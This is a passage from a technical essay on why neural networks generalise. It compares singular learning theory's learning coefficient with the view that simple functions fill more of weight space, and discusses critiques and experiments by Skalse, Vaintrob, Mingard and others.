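The theory also distinguishes a low test loss from a small generalisation gap. The average training loss of the Bayes predictor is L + (λ − 2ν)/n, so its average gap is 2ν/n, which doesn't depend on λ. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν is d/2 and the gap is d/n, the correction that AIC makes. In a singular model λ and ν can differ, and λ determines how well the Bayes predictor does on new data, while ν determines how far its training loss falls below its test loss on average.

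These formulas give the value of the average test loss, whereas VC and PAC-Bayes guarantees give bounds. The average is over both the posterior and the possible training sets, so the objection about uniformity does not apply. A posterior can include networks that have memorised noise, but they add little to the average loss if their total probability is small. However, the formulas provide no guarantee about a particular network or a particular training set. They also concern the log-probability of the correct answer, not the share of wrong labels.

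Averaging over the posterior matters more in singular models than in regular ones. In a regular model, the single best-fitting setting of the weights and the Bayes predictor have the same excess loss to leading order, d/(2n). Murfet and colleagues point out that in a singular model the best-fitting setting has an excess loss of C/n, where C is generally larger than the λ in the Bayes predictor's λ/n. They tested this on small networks with three inputs and three outputs. After ordinary training, they froze the early layers and averaged over the posterior for only the last layer or the last two, which together have 18 weights. Even this partial averaging gave a lower test loss than the trained weights.

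### Competition between regions

The free energy formula also applies to separate regions of weight space. Each region has its own lowest loss and its own λ, and its posterior probability is proportional to exp(−free energy). The region with the lowest free energy therefore receives almost all of the probability. Suppose region A contains simple solutions with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while region B contains more accurate but less degenerate ones with a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. Taking m as 1 in both, the values of nL + λ ln n are:

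| Examples | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 435 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 |

Region A is more probable until n reaches about 48,600. The advantage of a lower loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only as ln n, so the region with the lower loss always becomes more probable eventually. By these figures, the odds switch abruptly, from about 150 to 1 in favour of A at 48,000 examples to about 340 to 1 in favour of B at 49,200. On real data, random variation in the training set would make this switch come earlier or later. If the two regions' losses on a single example typically differ by 0.1, the shift would be about 2,400 examples in either direction.

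In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet regards these jumps as the main lesson of the theory. More data narrow the posterior around one answer in a regular model, but in a singular model the posterior can also move between qualitatively different solutions, with each move increasing complexity and improving the fit. If several solutions are equally accurate, the posterior eventually concentrates on those with the smallest λ. This happens without an added penalty because Bayes' rule already accounts for volume. Levine describes this as the theory's version of the saying that learning tends towards simple solutions, where "simple" means a small λ rather than few weights.

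However, Watanabe notes that the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest test loss. In the example, a Bayes predictor confined to region A has an expected loss of 0.10 + 5/n, and one confined to region B has 0.09 + 50/n. Region B predicts better from 4,500 examples onwards, but the posterior stays in the simpler region A until 48,600. With 10,000 examples, the posterior gives a loss of 0.1005, whereas region B would give 0.0950.

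### Exact values for linear networks

Calculating λ for a real architecture is difficult. Murfet recalls that each new model used to require a PhD student and serious algebraic geometry. The most complete results are for *deep linear networks*, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no activation function in between. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) gives exact formulas for λ and m in these networks.

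Take networks in which every layer is ten units wide, and suppose the true function has rank 2, meaning that its ten outputs depend on only two combinations of the ten inputs. Without biases, Aoyagi's formula gives:

| Matrices | Weights | Half the weights (BIC) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 42 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 38 |
| 8 | 800 | 400 | 36 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 800 | 36 |

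All five networks have the same hypothesis class, exactly the linear functions from ten inputs to ten outputs, so a uniform guarantee for the class is the same for all of them. BIC's penalty rises 16-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, but λ falls. With 10,000 examples, the predicted excess loss of the Bayes predictor drops from 0.0050 to 0.0036. This comparison is the clearest evidence that the parameter-function map can affect generalisation even when the set of functions stays fixed.

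The reason is the same as for the crossing (w₁w₂)². The network has to suppress eight directions that the true function doesn't use, and a product of several matrices can be close to zero in more ways than a single matrix can. If the true function has the full rank of 10, there is nothing to suppress, and λ is 50 at every depth. So λ depends on the data as well as on the architecture.

A hard restriction on rank would work better here. If one of the hidden layers had only two units, the network could express only functions of rank 2 or less, and Aoyagi's formula would give λ = 18 at any depth, half the 36 parameters needed to specify such a function. The wide, deep network's λ is twice as large. Degeneracy acts as a soft inductive bias towards low rank, in Wilson's sense, but it lowers λ less than fixing the right rank in advance would. Whatever the depth, adding biases to every layer raises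 λ by only half the number of outputs, an increase of 5 in these examples.

Lau and colleagues calculated λ from the same theory for many randomly chosen linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths from 100 to 2,000. λ again tended to fall with depth while the number of weights rose. But these results cover a favourable case. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) points out that they assume the true function is itself linear and the network can represent it exactly.

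The results are less complete for networks with nonlinear activation functions. Aoyagi extends the analysis to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound on λ for networks of the same depth with analytic activation functions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* obtains exact local values of λ for shallow networks with quadratic activation functions, and uses them to compare solutions that memorise with solutions that generalise. Nobody knows the exact value for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained network.

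A singular point doesn't always have an unusually low λ. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks with polynomial activation functions. The functions such a network can represent form a geometric set with singular points of its own. Graziani proves that at one type of these points, λ is exactly half the number of parameters that remain after subtracting the architecture's symmetries, and m is 1. The singularity in the set of functions therefore doesn't reduce λ any further than those symmetries already do.

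### What the theorems assume

The loss has to be analytic, or at least an analytic function multiplied by a positive one. Smoothness is not enough. The function exp(−1/w²) is smooth, but so flat at zero that the volume below ε is proportional to 1/sqrt(ln(1/ε)). This shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ exists. ReLU networks also fall outside the basic theorem, because the ReLU has a kink. Aoyagi handles this by dividing the inputs into regions where each unit is either on or off, so that the network's output is a polynomial in the weights within each region.

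The prior must give positive density to the degenerate solutions. Jeffreys' prior, which is designed to give results that do not depend on how the model is parameterised, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2. The benefit of degeneracy therefore depends on spreading the prior over weights, and a prior spread over distinguishable functions instead can remove it.

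The standard results also depend on the true distribution. They hold if the model contains it. Otherwise they need a condition called *relatively finite variance*, which requires, among other things, that all the best settings of the weights give the same predictions. Suppose a coin is fair but the model excludes every probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. The values 0.4 and 0.6 then fit equally well on average but give different predictions. After 10,000 tosses, chance will typically have made one of them fit better by about 40 units of log-probability, while ln n is only 9.2. Random effects of this kind grow as the square root of n, so they become much larger than the complexity penalty. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. If it holds, *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) gives a way to approximate the free energy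 without knowing the true distribution, even when the model does not contain it.

The formulas describe a fixed model as the number of examples grows without limit. The number of examples needed for them to be accurate depends on the singularity. For example, a model with ten weights between 0 and 1 whose excess loss is the square of their product has λ = 1/2 and m = 10. With 10,000 examples, the two penalty terms add up to about −15, but the true penalty can't be negative, and direct calculation gives about 0.03. The terms that don't grow with n are too large to ignore in this case. High multiplicities also occur in deep networks, and Aoyagi's formula gives m = 65 for the 16-matrix network in the table above.

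The infinite-data limit is a further problem for overparameterised networks. The theory describes the geometry of the expected loss and treats the training loss as a slightly noisy copy of it. But a network with a million weights can fit 50,000 training images perfectly while being nowhere near a minimum of the expected loss, for example by memorising wrong labels. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* replies that a few trillion tokens is much closer to infinity than to zero. Watanabe is more cautious and writes that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) begins to address this problem with bounds that use the same geometry but hold for a finite number of examples.

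Most importantly, the theorems concern Bayesian learning. Engineers usually train one network by gradient descent, without averaging over a posterior or drawing from one. The Gibbs predictor is closer to this practice because it also uses a single network. But Murfet told Filan that nobody has systematically worked out how its loss relates to the test error of a network trained by gradient descent. The formulas don't automatically hold for approximate Bayesian methods either. Shinichi Nakajima and Watanabe found that, for a network with one hidden layer, an approximate posterior can have different coefficients in its free energy and its test loss.

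Muta and Imaizumi have taken a step beyond the Bayesian setting. Their second theorem concerns how many functions one needs in order to approximate, to within τ, the loss of every network near a best solution. They show that this number is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ)

for constants C and ρ and any τ above ρ. The number of weights does not appear explicitly in the bound, which applies however the network was trained, as long as training ends in that neighbourhood. It is a uniform guarantee again, but over a small region whose richness λ controls. It holds only at scales coarser than ρ and assumes that the model can reach the lowest possible loss, and it does not show that gradient descent ends near a solution with a small λ.

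## The view that simple functions fill more of the weight space

Researchers around Ard Louis at Oxford, including Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and Joar Skalse, argue that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling find much the same solutions. Skalse states their position as two claims in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The first is that randomly drawn network weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones. The second is that training behaves, to a first approximation, like a random draw from the weights that fit the data. Gradient descent would then need no bias of its own towards simple functions, because they would already fill most of the weight space that fits the data.

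### Random weights and simple functions

Even a single unit with random weights is biased towards simple functions. Suppose it has one binary input x, and outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input and reverse the input. If w and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, each constant function has a probability of 3/8 and each of the other two has a probability of 1/8.

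Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the bias in a larger network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up about 1% of the time. If all the functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10^−39, and ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

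The common functions were also simple. The measure of simplicity was *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. It is roughly the number of new patterns that appear as one reads through the function's 128 outputs, written as a string. The size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function gave similar results, as did two measures of how easily a change in the input changes the output. For a convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the measure was the *critical sample ratio*, the share of images that have an input very close by that the network labels differently.

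These measures don't always agree. The parity function of all seven bits has a very short program, but flipping any bit changes its output, so it has the highest possible complexity when measured by sensitivity. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures the regularities of the real world.

Their theoretical argument comes from earlier work on many kinds of input-output map, including the folding of RNA. It gives

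P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The argument doesn't prove that a network is biased, only that any strong bias must favour simple functions. It is also an upper limit. A function with a high probability has to be simple, but a simple function may still have a low probability.

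### Weakening the bias

The greater number of complex functions counteracts a preference for simple ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability of about 2^−K, every level of complexity is equally likely overall. If the bias were slightly weaker, with each function's probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 would together be 2^16, or about 65,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20.

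Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the bias towards simple functions. They replaced the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off for large inputs. A tanh network's outputs become more erratic as the spread of its random weights increases. With a spread of 1, in their units, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a spread of 8, each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that together they were more likely than the simple ones.

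They then trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. The networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing on any target.

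Larger starting weights also change how gradient descent proceeds, so the extra mistakes might have come from training rather than the bias. Mingard and colleagues checked this by predicting the complexity of the learned functions without using information about the training process. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training examples. The predictions followed the main trends for both kinds of network, across several targets and training set sizes.

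In another test, they discarded every learned function above a complexity limit and then raised the limit. The unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to the limit, as the classical bound for a finite class suggests. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed once the limit had passed the target's complexity, because the network almost never learned the extra functions that a higher limit allowed.

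The researchers could vary the bias for image data but could not calculate the prediction. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images made more errors as the spread of the starting weights increased, which is consistent with the Boolean results.

### From volume to test error

A short argument connects the volume of weights that compute the right function to test error. Suppose the labels contain no noise, and random weights compute the true function with probability P. Those weights fit every possible training set. Weights with a test error above t fit n examples with probability at most exp(−tn), so on average they take up no more than that share of the weight space after the data have ruled out the rest. A random draw from the weights that fit is therefore bad with probability at most exp(−tn)/P. Setting this equal to δ gives

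test error ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / n

This is the classical bound for functions with no training errors, except that ln(1/P) replaces ln|H|. If P is 2^−1000 and there are 50,000 training examples, the test error is at most 1.4% with 95% confidence, however many other functions the network can express.

The argument works only if P is large, but the law above only limits how large P can be. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) shows that P is large for one meaning of "simple". Suppose the network is a ReLU network of width W and depth D, and a smaller network, of width w and depth d, computes the target closely. One can place the small network inside the large one and give every spare unit a bias so negative that it never switches on. The weights leading out of those units can then take any value. If the small network is 10 units wide and the large one 1,000, about 99% of the weights between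 hidden layers are free. The remaining weights need only be approximately right, so the target takes up a substantial volume.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, random weights that fit n training examples provably have an error of at most wdWD/n, where the target has width w and depth d and the network has width W and depth D. Error here means the chance that a prediction misses the true value by more than a fixed tolerance. For a target of width 10 and depth 3 inside a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights.

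The guarantee gets weaker as the network gets wider, so it can't explain why widening a network often helps. A little label noise also makes it uninformative. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least of order Wε, where W is the width, so at a width of 1,000 one wrong label in a thousand is enough. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could use this learning rule in practice. They study it because it has no preference for simplicity beyond the one built into the architecture.

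### Gradient descent compared with Bayesian sampling

Theorists who credit the optimiser reject the second claim, that training resembles a random draw. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested it by training the same network a million times. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and learned to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run ended when the network first fitted all of these images. They recorded how it labelled 100 test images and treated each distinct set of labels as a function. For comparison, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, which gives the Bayesian posterior for an infinitely wide network of this type.

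| | Gradient descent | Bayesian sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Share of runs that gave one of the 913 functions found by both | 97.70% | 99.96% |

There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images, but the same few dozen accounted for 90% of the runs under both methods. The two methods typically gave each of these functions probabilities that agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothes, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that the preference for good functions comes mainly from the parameter-function map, and that the choice of optimiser and its settings matters less.

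The agreement is less surprising than the number 10^30 makes it seem. Two classifiers that are each about 98% accurate must give nearly the same labels to 100 images. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability from the error rates on individual images. Most of the agreement therefore comes from both methods having high error rates on the same images. This is still evidence that the methods share a bias, but it concerns 100 error rates rather than 10^30 separate probabilities.

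The comparison also relies on a Gaussian process, which leaves out feature learning, because random weights fit the training data too rarely to be found by direct sampling at this scale. For a convolutional network separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the 2018 paper's error bound of 13.4% implies that random weights would fit 10,000 images with a probability of about 10^−620.

### Guess-and-check

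The random draw can be carried out in practice when there are only a few training images. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every weight of a small convolutional network uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified the whole training set correctly, a method they call *guess-and-check*. The tasks had two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training images. The network had more than 10,000 weights, enough to fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so bad solutions existed. But the random solutions did far better, with about the same accuracy as those found by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions occupy more of the weight space than bad ones, an idea known as the *volume hypothesis*.

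This conclusion depends on how Chiang and colleagues made the comparison. They rescaled each network's weights to a standard size and compared only networks with similar training losses. In a talk on the paper, they say that gradient descent would do much better without matching on loss, because most random solutions have a higher loss. But reaching a low loss is what gradient descent does, so the matching removes part of the effect they wanted to measure.

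Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. With starting weights between −1 and 1, the network's outputs are so large that the loss almost vanishes once every training image is on the right side of the boundary. The gradients vanish too, so training effectively stops. They trained 2,000 networks to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. With these starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy, against 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard, smaller scale, gradient descent averaged 96.3%. Scale didn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class a ReLU network chooses.

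Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on this task, so random selection accounts for roughly 33 of the 46 percentage points that a well-trained network gains over guessing. By that count, Chiang and colleagues are right that most of the generalisation doesn't need gradient descent. However, gradient descent still reduces the error substantially, from 17.2% to 3.7%. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from weights that guess-and-check had found, it improved the test accuracy in almost every case, even though those weights already fitted the training data perfectly.

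They then changed the width and depth of three types of network and compared the average accuracy of the two methods.

| Change to the network | Guess-and-check | Gradient descent | Chance that random weights fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | About the same | Better | About the same |
| Deeper | Worse | Worse or unchanged | Lower |

Peleg and Hein credit the gain from width to gradient descent, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. They attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, because both methods did worse in deeper networks. This harm may be specific to very small training sets, and they expect depth to help guess-and-check as well when there is enough data. The table's results may also not generalise, since theorists have proved that in matrix factorisation, a common simplified model of a network, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better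 with depth.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mingard and colleagues, whose Bayesian sample was slightly more accurate than gradient descent. Part of the reason may be that the random draws differ. Guess-and-check accepts any network that classifies the training images correctly, however narrowly. The Gaussian process in the MNIST comparison had to fit target outputs of +1 and −1, which excludes most of the narrow fits. Chiang and colleagues found that, among networks with perfect training accuracy, those with a lower loss did better on new images. A random draw from the low-loss networks may therefore be much closer in accuracy to gradient descent than a draw from all the networks that fit the training data.

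Nobody has settled whether this view holds for networks of practical size. Even with two classes, random guessing gets 32 labels right only about once in four billion attempts, and the number of attempts guess-and-check needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues switched to methods such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time and keeps the changes that help. These also generalised about as well as gradient descent, but Chiang and colleagues admit that this isn't direct evidence about volume, because such methods no longer draw weights at random. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) still describes the experimental results as seemingly contradictory.

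### Training without randomness

A narrower version of the argument for the optimiser is that networks generalise because small batches add noise to gradient descent. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed this noise by computing every gradient from the whole training set. On CIFAR-10 without randomly altered images, a ResNet-18 reached 89.17% accuracy with full-batch training, compared with 84.32% for small batches with standard settings and 90.07% for small batches with carefully chosen ones. With randomly altered images, full-batch training reached 95.67%.

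Small batches are therefore not essential to good generalisation. But the full-batch runs that did this well also used explicit regularisation and limits on the size of the gradients, so they don't show that plain gradient descent is enough. In one comparison on a fixed dataset ten times the usual size, full-batch training reached 88.44% without these additions and 95.11% with them. The experiment is evidence against theories based on noise, but every run still followed the gradient, so it isn't evidence against theories in which gradient descent itself selects a solution, such as one with a small norm.

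Broader comparisons of optimisers are also consistent with both sides. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that 11 gradient-based methods and two others all produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model, although their accuracy differed. Something the methods share must explain that advantage. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that this shared factor is the architecture, not the loss. The guess-and-check results held when the loss function changed, but disappeared when the usual architecture was replaced with one designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

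### Total volume and the rate at which it shrinks

Both this view and singular learning theory explain generalisation by volume. Valle-Pérez and his colleagues measure how much of the weight space gives a particular function, whereas the learning coefficient λ in singular learning theory describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens, so a large total volume doesn't imply a small λ.

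In the earlier comparison of two minima, for example, the minimum with four gently curved directions has the higher λ (2 rather than 1) but also the larger volume at any tolerance above 0.0001.

The total volume includes the constant factors that λ ignores. It also depends on the prior, so a bell curve that favours small weights can give a different ranking of functions from one that allows large weights, but λ is the same for any prior that gives positive density to the relevant solutions. Skalse's main objection to singular learning theory is based on this difference, since a function with a small λ need not be simple.

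### The assumption that targets are simple

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the target function is simple. The *no free lunch theorem* states that no learner does better than any other on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all possible target functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that real problems have structure, and Madhow and Wang assume that a small network can compute the target, but neither assumption follows from the properties of neural networks.

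Micah Goldblum and colleagues gathered evidence for this view in 2023. They showed that networks designed for images can compress the labels of datasets from seemingly unrelated fields, which would be impossible if those labels had no pattern. They also found that language models, even with random weights, are more likely to generate simple sequences than complex ones. These results suggest that one general bias towards simplicity can serve many tasks.

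The error bounds in the 2018 paper allow a more direct check, because they depend on how likely random weights are to produce the real labels. A fair coin would produce a given set of 10,000 binary labels with a probability of about 10^−3,010. Random weights in the convolutional network produce the MNIST labels with a probability of 10^−620, which is far higher, so these labels are simple for this network. The probability fell steeply when some labels were random, as in Wilson's Gaussian process experiment.

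The evidence is much weaker for CIFAR-10. With its ten categories split into two groups, the bound of 48.5% corresponds to a probability of about 10^−2,880, much closer to the coin's. The trained network got 32% of new images wrong. The labels of photographs may still be simple in some other sense, but the untrained network's bias captured little of that simplicity. Mingard and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that the bias at initialisation is only part of the explanation. They expect feature learning, which gradient descent probably makes possible, to be important on large datasets, and they suggest that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

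## Whether singularities account for generalisation in real networks

Singular learning theory relates the average test loss of a Bayesian learner to the learning coefficient λ. For this to explain why real networks do well on new data, solutions with a small λ must predict well on real problems, and the networks must have enough data for λ, which is defined in a limit, to describe them. Joar Skalse challenged the first assumption in 2023, and Dmitry Vaintrob challenged the second in 2026. Researchers have meanwhile estimated λ in trained networks, and their results, written λ-hat, may be informative even if both critics are right.

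### A small λ without a simple function

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse uses a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

In Skalse's example, the training set is a single point with input 1 and label 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would guess the constant. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the smallest λ because it leaves the most parameters free to move, so a learner that favours a small λ would prefer x⁴, the most complicated of the five.

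The example doesn't quite work as stated. If the inputs vary enough for the data to identify the polynomial, the excess loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in its five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so the learning coefficient λ is the sum of their separate contributions. Each contributes 1/2 whether its true value is zero or one, since (θ₂θ₃)² is zero along two crossing lines and (θ₂θ₃ − 1)² is zero along a smooth curve. All five functions therefore have λ = 5/2.

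The constant and x⁴ differ only in multiplicity, which is 7 and 11 respectively. The higher multiplicity still makes x⁴ slightly easier to learn, but through the weaker ln ln n term of the free energy. If every input is 1, as in Skalse's training set, the data constrain only the sum of the coefficients, and λ is 1/2 at every solution.

A clearer example is the one-parameter model f(x) = (1 − θ⁴)x, with θ between −1 and 1. Setting θ = 0 gives f(x) = x. When this is the target function, the excess loss is proportional to θ⁸ near θ = 0, and λ is 1/8. Setting θ = 1 or −1 gives the zero function. When this is the target, the loss is quadratic near those points, and λ is 1/2. If the inputs have a mean square of 1 and the tolerance on the squared error is 10^−8, the values of θ within tolerance cover a length of 0.2 for f(x) = x and 0.00005 for the zero function, although the zero function is simpler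 by most measures. Writing the model as θ⁴x gives the same set of functions but swaps the two lengths, so the zero function is favoured instead.

Whether a small λ corresponds to simplicity depends on the parameter-function map. Skalse concludes that the theory guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior built into the learner. The theorems hold for both good and bad maps, so they can't show that real problems suit the map that neural networks have.

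Skalse also doubts that the posterior concentrates at the most singular points when the loss has kinks, as it does in ReLU networks. For the crossing (w₁w₂)², with both weights between 0 and 1, the share of good settings that have both weights below 0.1 rises from 42% at a tolerance of 10^−6 to 69% at 10^−12, and approaches 100% as the tolerance tightens further. If the loss is instead the smaller of w₁ and w₂, which also vanishes along both axes, the share stays at about 10% for any small tolerance. Smooth activation functions can approximate a ReLU, so Skalse considers the kinks a serious problem only when they are combined with a limit of infinite data.

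### How networks can generalise and why they do

Murfet replied in the comments that λ measures how much information it takes to refine weights that are already nearly right. It was never meant to measure the complexity of the function itself, as Kolmogorov complexity does by measuring the information needed to specify a function from scratch. He agreed that an architecture could make a simple function take more information to refine than a complicated one.

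Murfet then separated two questions that people treat as one and call the generalisation puzzle. The first is how an overparameterised model can generalise at all, given that criteria such as BIC penalise every parameter. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from open questions about the infinite-data limit, the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and the condition of relatively finite variance.

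The other question is why neural networks, out of all possible overparameterised models, generalise on natural data. Murfet said the theory is far from answering it. An answer would need to use some fact about neural networks, and the theory's only such facts were values and bounds of λ for a few simple architectures. The Gibbs predictor's loss is L + (λ + ν)/n, so the theory does reduce the question to why networks on natural data have a low best loss L, a low λ and a low singular fluctuation ν. Murfet said he didn't know much about that.

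Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. They still disagreed about how much the theory had achieved. Skalse never found the first question very mysterious, because an ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable model. He expects more progress on the second from studying the bias of the parameter-function map. Murfet regards the reduction to L, λ and ν as a real step. They agreed that popular accounts had blurred the two questions, and Murfet had met people who believed that the theory had settled both. They also agreed that the theory is most likely to succeed in explaining abrupt changes during learning.

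Skalse accepts that a small λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. He objects that this has to be added as an assumption, and that anyone who also assumes a bias towards simple functions in the parameter-function map no longer needs the theory to explain generalisation. His objection seems right about explaining generalisation, but it leaves open whether λ is useful to measure, which depends partly on how much data the limit requires.

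### Learning the zero function

Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, picked a problem that ought to favour the theory. The network has one input, 128 hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

The model has 256 parameters, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the target function is zero. The Hessian of the expected loss is zero when all the a's and b's are zero.

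Vaintrob took λ to be 64. If all 128 output weights a are zero, the network computes the zero function whatever the input weights b are. This constrains 128 directions, and half of 128 is 64. The argument gives only an upper limit on λ, but he believed the other degeneracies were too weak to lower it.

He then asked how much of this structure a finite dataset can reveal. One can write the network's output as a sum of *Hermite polynomials*, which are polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. The excess loss is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, with one term for each degree k. Only odd degrees occur, because tanh is an odd function. Each term is a *mode*, a separate way for the output to differ from zero.

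The squared coefficients shrink very quickly as k increases, roughly as e^(−π√k). The number π here is twice the distance from the real line to the nearest complex number at which tanh becomes infinite. A mode affects the posterior only if n times its squared coefficient is not small, so mode k hardly matters until n reaches about e^(π√k). Each mode that does matter can add at most about 1/2 to λ-hat. Ignoring constant factors, this gives:

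| Examples | Modes that matter | Highest possible λ-hat |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6.6 million | 13 | 6.5 |
| 5 × 10^13 | 51 | 25.5 |
| 6 × 10^21 | 128 | 64 |

The limit in the last column grows as the square of ln n. Vaintrob conjectures that λ-hat grows in the same way, up to a constant factor, until it levels off at λ. His sampling experiment agreed with this, though he warns that such sampling is notoriously finicky and the measurement could be flawed. On this account, measuring a λ of 64 would take more data than anybody will ever collect, and at realistic amounts of data the network is far simpler than λ suggests. That simplicity helps generalisation, but it means that the singularity is not the cause.

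### The corrected limit

The value of 64 is wrong for this network. Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed out the error in a comment on the post. The exact value appears in Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, which studies the same network with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, a change that should not affect λ here. For H hidden units, with s the whole-number part of √H,

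λ = (H + s² + s) / (4s + 2)

For 128 units, s is 11 and λ is about 5.65.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives a counting rule that explains this number. The rule adds the powers of x in the Taylor series of tanh (1, 3, 5 and so on) until the total reaches 128, the number of input weights. The first eleven powers, 1 to 21, add up to 121, and the remaining 7 counts as 7/23 of the next term. The number of terms counted, 11.3, is 2λ. The terms stand for combinations of weights that the data constrain. Shrinking all the input weights together suppresses the higher powers of x so strongly that the data constrain the equivalent of only about 11 combinations instead of 128.

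The value of 64 is correct if the input weights stay fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained, because the model is then regular. Training the 128 input weights as well lowers the Bayes predictor's expected excess loss from 64/n to 5.65/n. Watanabe shows that the benefit can also be large with many inputs and outputs. With 100 of each and 10,000 hidden units, the excess loss is about 500,000/n with fixed input weights and at most about 13,737/n with trained ones. Degeneracy clearly improves predictions here, at least when the true function is zero and n is very large compared with the width.

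The correction also changes Vaintrob's conclusion about the amount of data. A λ-hat of 5.65 requires only about 11 modes, which by the rule above become relevant at a few million examples, a large but not astronomical number for a network with 256 parameters. He accepted the correction but replied that the underlying problem remains, and he is right for wider networks of this type. With 10,000 hidden units, the exact λ is 50, which requires about 100 modes and therefore at least 10^19 examples.

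It is less clear how far the argument extends to other networks. The post says that it covers any analytic activation function and that the theory fares worse in messier settings. Gerraty objects that in a two-layer linear network, λ stops depending on the width once the network is wide enough. The amount of data needed to reach the limit may then not grow with width either. He expects something similar for certain ReLU networks. The large numbers in Vaintrob's example thus come partly from the tanh function, whose Taylor series contains every odd power.

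### Losses that are almost singular

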